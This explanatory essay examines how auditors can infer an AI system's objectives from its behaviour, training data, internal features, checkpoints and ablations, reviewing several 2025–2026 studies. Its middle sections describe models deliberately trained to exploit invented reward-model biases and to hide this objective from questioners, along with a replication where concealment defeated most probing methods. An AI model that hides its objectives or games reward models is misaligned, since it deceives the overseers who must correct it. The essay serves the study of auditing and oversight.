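An auditor who could predict what a system will do in a new situation might not need to know its objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an easier version of this prediction problem. The observer knows the system's objective and knows that it chooses whatever it expects to achieve that objective best. The system also correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, but the observer does not know its beliefs about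 other environments.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for patients whose blood pressure is at one of two levels. In the training data, the treatments have these success rates:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Second level | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The AI must now treat people who also take a second drug that puts everyone at the first level. The data don't show how the 60% who would otherwise be at the second level will respond. Treatment 1 might work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The AI could believe that treatment 1 is up to 80 percentage points better or up to 40 points worse, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though its only aim is for patients to recover.

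Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned a proxy. Suppose the AI's own measure indicates recovery for at least 90% of patients who have truly recovered. The range then widens to between 64 points worse and 82 points better. With no known connection between the proxy and recovery, the range is 100 points in either direction, so the observer learns nothing. The same is true if the system has information only that some part of the environment has changed, but not how.

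### Evidence that narrows the range

Watching the system in several environments helps. Armstrong and Mindermann summarise a 2016 result by Amin and Singh: if an analyst sees optimal behaviour in every possible environment, only the scale of the reward and an added constant remain unknown. Even one more environment can be enough in a simple case. In the gamble, suppose the analyst learns from the agent's choices that the gamble is worth 1 both when the rooms are equally likely and when red has a probability of 60%:

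0.5 × red + 0.5 × blue = 1

0.6 × red + 0.4 × blue = 1

The only solution is 1 for each room, which rules out 101 and −99. For the medical AI, Bellot and colleagues prove that the range of possible beliefs narrows if the AI has also learned the true effects of its decisions in other experiments. But more environments don't solve the problem of the unknown planner, because a planner that ignores the reward can fit behaviour in all of them.

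Changing the discount factor can work in the same way. Let x be the reward for starting to wait and y the reward at the end. If waiting is worth 1.35 with a factor of 0.9 and 1.2 with a factor of 0.8, then

x + 0.9y = 1.35 and x + 0.8y = 1.2

so x = 0 and y = 1.5. An auditor can rarely change the discount factor of a finished system, so this would usually require training another one.

Training again also makes it possible to vary one term of the objective at a time. In the two-answer example, the logarithm of the odds of the better answer is

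log(reference odds) + (difference in reward)/β

This is −1.20 when β = 1 and −0.20 when β = 0.5. It rises by 1 as 1/β rises from 1 to 2, so the difference in reward must be 1. The remaining −2.20 comes from the reference model, which the analyst does not need to see. Similarly, training with two values of λ separates r_aux from r_main, up to a constant for each question. Both calculations assume that training reached the optimum each time, and they recover the training objective, not any goal inside the system.

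Combining different kinds of data can also help, but only if each kind provides information that the others don't. Skalse and colleagues note that within a single environment, most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities.

### The Alignment Auditor

When the data allow many rewards, an analyst can report the whole range instead of choosing one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this for language models. They tested their method on models whose training reward they knew:

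1. They trained small open models with PPO and a KL penalty to continue prompts without toxic language. A separate toxicity classifier supplied the reward.
2. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model.
3. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, θ · φ(y), and that the trained model's continuation probably has the higher reward. The probability is σ of the difference, as in the assistant's reward model.
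4. They started with a broad prior distribution over the weights θ and used the pairs to update it, in five rounds. The result is a distribution over possible rewards, called the posterior.

The inferred reward captured the right pattern, but imperfectly. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75.2% of pairs, and it would rank a toxic text below a non-toxic one about 83% of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter model, these figures were 77.3% and 92%. In a separate test with a reward for helpfulness, the pairwise figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

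Bou and colleagues then trained the original model again, using the average inferred reward instead of the classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that the inferred reward is useful for training, but weaker evidence that it is the true reward, because the test used the same kind of prompts and the same starting model. Different rewards are most likely to lead to the same behaviour under those conditions.

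The paper also reports that updating in five rounds produced a much narrower posterior than updating once. The logarithm of its volume fell from −196 to −897, while pairwise accuracy stayed about the same. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. The difference must therefore come from the amount of data or the method's approximations, so it doesn't show that splitting the data reduces ambiguity.

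When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, high uncertainty about the reward distinguished the affected continuations from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier scored only 0.55 to 0.58. Uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data, but much of this correlation arises because the reward is a weighted sum of standardised features, so its variance automatically grows as those features move away from their average.

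The remaining uncertainty covers only the weights θ, not whether the true reward is a weighted sum of these features or whether the assumed link between reward and behaviour is right. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is restrictive and that the results depend on feature quality.

The choice of comparison model also matters. In the two-answer example, suppose the auditor pairs answers from the trained model with answers from the reference model. When the two answers differ, the trained model's answer is the better one 73% of the time. This correctly implies a reward difference of 1, because the reference probabilities cancel out. If the auditor instead used a comparison model that gave both answers equally often, the same calculation would give −1.20. Collecting more pairs would then narrow the posterior around a value with the wrong sign.

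## What audits, checkpoints and ablations can show

As well as a finished system's behaviour, an auditor may be able to examine the training data and the network's internal activity, copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), or a second model trained without one of the terms in the training objective (an ablation).

### A model with a known objective

To test whether audits work, someone has to know the right answer in advance. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, therefore planted an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, and asked other researchers to find it. They trained the model in four ways:

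1. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, and generated documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described these biases as real. According to the documents, for example, recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. The model then had further pretraining on this text.
2. They fine-tuned the model on example answers that exploited 47 of the biases.
3. They used reinforcement learning with a reward that simulated a reward model with those 47 biases.
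4. They trained the model to conceal all this. One of the 47 biases was a very low score for any answer that acknowledged such flaws, and some of the reinforcement-learning prompts tried to draw out an admission.

The intended objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, according to what the model had learned about them. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would behave the same way on the 47 biases used in training, so Marks and colleagues tested the five biases they had held out. The model exploited these more often after steps 2 and 3, although no training example had shown it doing so.

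In another test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. The model then answered a question about a different article. It tended to apply the new bias, and did so more often than when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. The original model and the model after step 1 showed almost no such difference.

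These results count strongly against the explanation that the model had only learned separate habits. They don't establish an internal objective, and Marks and colleagues don't claim they do. By their definition, a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across many settings, including new ones. This is stricter than the requirement for a fitted reward, which only has to match past behaviour.

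### Four blind teams

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had to explain one odd behaviour, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. This behaviour was one of the held-out biases, so the fine-tuning data contained no examples of it. A correct report had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of those biases.

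| Team | Access | Hours worked | Researcher-hours | How the team found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Internal features |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Prefilled answers, then internal features |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Prefilled answers and keyword searches |
| 4 | Prompts only | 14+ | 70+ | Did not find it |

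The first three teams succeeded by finding the invented documents, which made up about 1 in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model about reward-model biases.

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on documents about reward-model biases.

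Team 3 began the model's answer with words to the effect that it should remember not to mention something, then let the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team terms to search for. But the team first found one of the documents through a luckier search, for an invented person's name that appeared in the reinforcement-learning data.

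Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search tool could find the documents from the same sentence. The tool uses a small separate model to match texts by meaning and never uses the audited model, so finding the documents does not establish that Team 1 read the objective out of the network.

SAEs sometimes worked where searching for similar texts failed. When the model put chocolate in a recipe, the search mostly returned other recipes, but the active features included one for reward-model biases. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the project, describes such features as causing the model to add chocolate. The paper itself is more cautious, reporting that artificially changing these features strongly affected the behaviour, but that for some biases, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, which the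 researchers could not explain.

Team 3 had the weights but only used prompts and the training data. Its success suggests that Team 4 was held back mainly by not having the data. Without the data, Team 4 couldn't rule out that developers had directly trained every odd behaviour. But access wasn't the only difference between the teams. Team 4's researchers came from outside Anthropic and had one day instead of two for the second part of the task.

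Three successes in three attempts are also weak evidence about how often audits work. If teams with this much access succeeded only 37% of the time, all three would still succeed in about one game in twenty. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after a member in New York found the documents before most of the Californians were awake. Every team examined the same model, so the game can't be used to estimate how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

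### The replication, and what planting makes easier

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They kept the invented documents but replaced steps 2 and 3 with DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. They then used another round of DPO to train the model to conceal the objective. The resulting model again exploited the held-out biases.

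The replicated model was also harder to question than the original. In the original study, when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation as well as its own, the simulated user revealed the model's biases in 1.2% of transcripts. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of the assistant revealed them 11.4% of the time. In the replication, both methods almost always failed after the model was trained to conceal its biases, and so did an automated questioner that could write the start of the model's answers.

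Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made SAE that had never been trained on the invented documents, and found a feature that was active both when the model processed those documents and when it exploited several different biases. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, and no blind team took part, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised its importance. The replication therefore confirms that the training method works, but not that auditors can find the objective.

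The main limitation of both studies is that the training data described the objective. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the model more likely to talk about the objective and made the relevant features easier to find. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts their model produced contained information about the biases.

An objective that arises from a mixture of losses might not be written down anywhere. The imaginary company's assistant names sources because of a coincidence in its ratings. No document describes this, so an auditor searching for "reward model" would find nothing and would have to notice a statistical pattern in the ratings instead. The game shows that a skilled team can find an objective when the training data describe it explicitly, which is a much easier task.

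### Following the reward through training

Checkpoints can help when no document describes what training rewarded. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, present a method called Obj-Disco that uses them to describe a reward in plain language. It requires several checkpoints and the reward for each answer, and builds up a list of objectives one at a time:

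1. Each checkpoint answers the same prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. The program selects the prompts where the current list predicts the rewards worst. If the list so far contains only "more detail" and predicts 0.5 for an answer that earned 0.8, the missing 0.3 needs another explanation.
3. A language model reads how the answers to these prompts changed over training and proposes objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity".
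4. Another language model, the judge, scores the answers on each proposal. The program then keeps the proposal that most improves the prediction

reward ≈ w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_k s_k

where s_k is the judge's score for objective k and w_k is its fitted weight, which can't be negative.

5. Before adding the proposal to the list, the program checks that different judges give similar scores from its description alone, and that the scores follow a fairly smooth trend across checkpoints.
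6. It repeats the process until the list reaches a length chosen by the user.

The weights are only as informative as the variation in the answers. If detail and length always rise by the same amount, weights of 0.6 and 0 predict exactly the same rewards as 0.3 and 0.3. The list also describes the reward, not everything that changed the model. A separate loss on unrated text could alter the answers without appearing in the reward model's score. (The researchers also tried the method on supervised fine-tuning, with the negative loss in place of the reward, so an auditor could in principle analyse an added loss separately.)

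### How well Obj-Disco works

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on rewards they had built themselves, each the equally weighted sum of three objectives. For summaries, these were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on the known reward, ran Obj-Disco, and trained new models on the reward it inferred. They then calculated

Model-Fit = average true reward of the new model / average true reward of the original trained model

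Obj-Disco was the only method that consistently exceeded 90%, both here and with several published reward models. A simpler method, which asks a language model for the whole list at once, sometimes came close.

This does not mean that Obj-Disco found 90% of the objectives, because Model-Fit doesn't subtract the reward the model received before training. If the untrained model already averages 0.70 and the trained one 0.80, a new model that learned nothing from its training still scores 88%. With learned reward models, the ratio also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Average rewards of 1 and 2 give 50%, but adding 10 to every reward gives 92%, even though neither model behaves differently. The PGR measure from the weak-to-strong experiments avoids both problems by subtracting a baseline.

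In one dialogue test, the true objectives were thoroughness, ethics and clarity, but Obj-Disco was set to find five objectives. The first three on its list closely matched the true ones. The other two, empathy and personalised follow-up questions, were not in the reward, but an auditor who didn't know the right number of objectives could easily take them for real ones.

In a harder test, the researchers trained a model with a published reward model for helpfulness, on prompts that often contained harmful requests. Obj-Disco listed an objective that a judge classed as misaligned, such as greater permissiveness about illegal acts, in 20 of 34 trials. Asking for the whole list at once produced no misaligned objectives in any trial. Choosing from 15 objectives prepared in advance produced one in 15 trials, but the difference from Obj-Disco was not statistically significant. In a small comparison,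 the full method found a misaligned objective in three of four trials, compared with one of four for a version that used only the first and last checkpoints.

Individual trials can also contradict each other. One listed more permissiveness about illegal acts with a weight of 0.08, while another listed less endorsement of them with a weight of 0.03. A single trial that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe, though ten such trials are better. When the researchers replaced a harmful objective with one that discouraged harmful advice and retrained the model, ten trials found no misaligned objective. At the earlier detection rate, all ten would miss such an objective by chance about once in 7,000 attempts.

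Human judges gave more modest support. When they saw an answer from the original trained model, they picked the Obj-Disco model's answer as the most similar 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next best method and 25% by chance. When they saw examples chosen to illustrate an objective, they identified that objective from four options 39.9% of the time.

Chen and colleagues describe the objectives they discover as causal. Retraining shows that the whole list can produce similar behaviour, but not that each objective on it is needed. Testing whether an objective is needed requires removing it and retraining.

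### What removing a term measures

An ablation trains one model with a term and another without it, keeping the data, the starting parameters and everything else the same. If Y is some measured behaviour, the effect of term A in the presence of term B is

Y(A and B) − Y(B)

This isn't the effect A would have on its own, which is Y(A) − Y(neither). The two can be completely different.

Suppose naming a source makes the assistant's answers slightly clumsier and costs 0.2 in the reward model's score. The developers add a bonus of 0.3 for naming a source and another of 0.3 for giving the reader a way to check the answer. In practice, naming a source always earns both, and nothing else earns either. With no KL penalty, the best policy is as follows:

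| Bonuses in the reward | Net gain from naming a source | Answers that name a source |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | All |
| Source bonus only | 0.1 | All |
| Checking bonus only | 0.1 | All |
| Neither | −0.2 | None |

Removing either bonus alone changes nothing, so two separate ablations would make it seem that neither matters, but when both are removed the assistant stops naming sources. If each bonus were instead 0.15, the assistant would name sources only when it earned both, and each ablation would wrongly make the removed bonus seem responsible for the whole effect.

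The remedy is to test combinations, but n added terms have 2^n combinations. Verma's search agent has four extra terms, so it would need 16 training runs, or several times that many to allow for random variation between seeds.

Marks and colleagues ran ablations that removed whole stages of training, and the results show the same difficulty. The model exploited held-out and new biases much less when it was trained without the invented documents, which is good evidence that the documents mattered. It still learned the objective without the example answers, but reinforcement learning trained the same 47 behaviours as the examples, so this shows only that the examples weren't necessary when reinforcement learning followed.

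It is also hard to keep everything else the same. Sheshadri and colleagues found that fine-tuning on high-scoring answers alone generalised worse to held-out biases than DPO did. But DPO also used low-scoring answers, so the data changed along with the loss, and the comparison can't isolate how the form of the loss affects whether a model learns a general objective or a set of habits. Even deleting a single term from the loss can change the size of the gradient, and with it the effective learning rate.

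An ablation's result also depends on when developers remove the term and which data they test on. As in the examples of fading a weight to zero, a temporary auxiliary loss can have a lasting effect that appears only on new inputs. Developers would miss this effect if they removed the term late in training or tested only on the training data.

None of these methods identifies the target, so auditors have to learn it from the designers. The table shows which of the other senses of "objective" each kind of evidence is relevant to.

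| Evidence | Sense of "objective" | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on held-out cases | Fitted reward, tested in new situations | Different goals can still predict the same behaviour |
| Audit of training data and internal features | Training objective; tentatively, internal objective | Success may depend on a document that describes the goal; an active feature need not be a goal |
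| Checkpoints with reward scores | Training objective, but only the part in the reward | Properties that change together can't be separated; a high Model-Fit can hide missing objectives |
| Ablation of one term | Training objective, through the term's effect on behaviour | Either of two redundant terms appears to do nothing; either of two jointly necessary terms appears to do everything |
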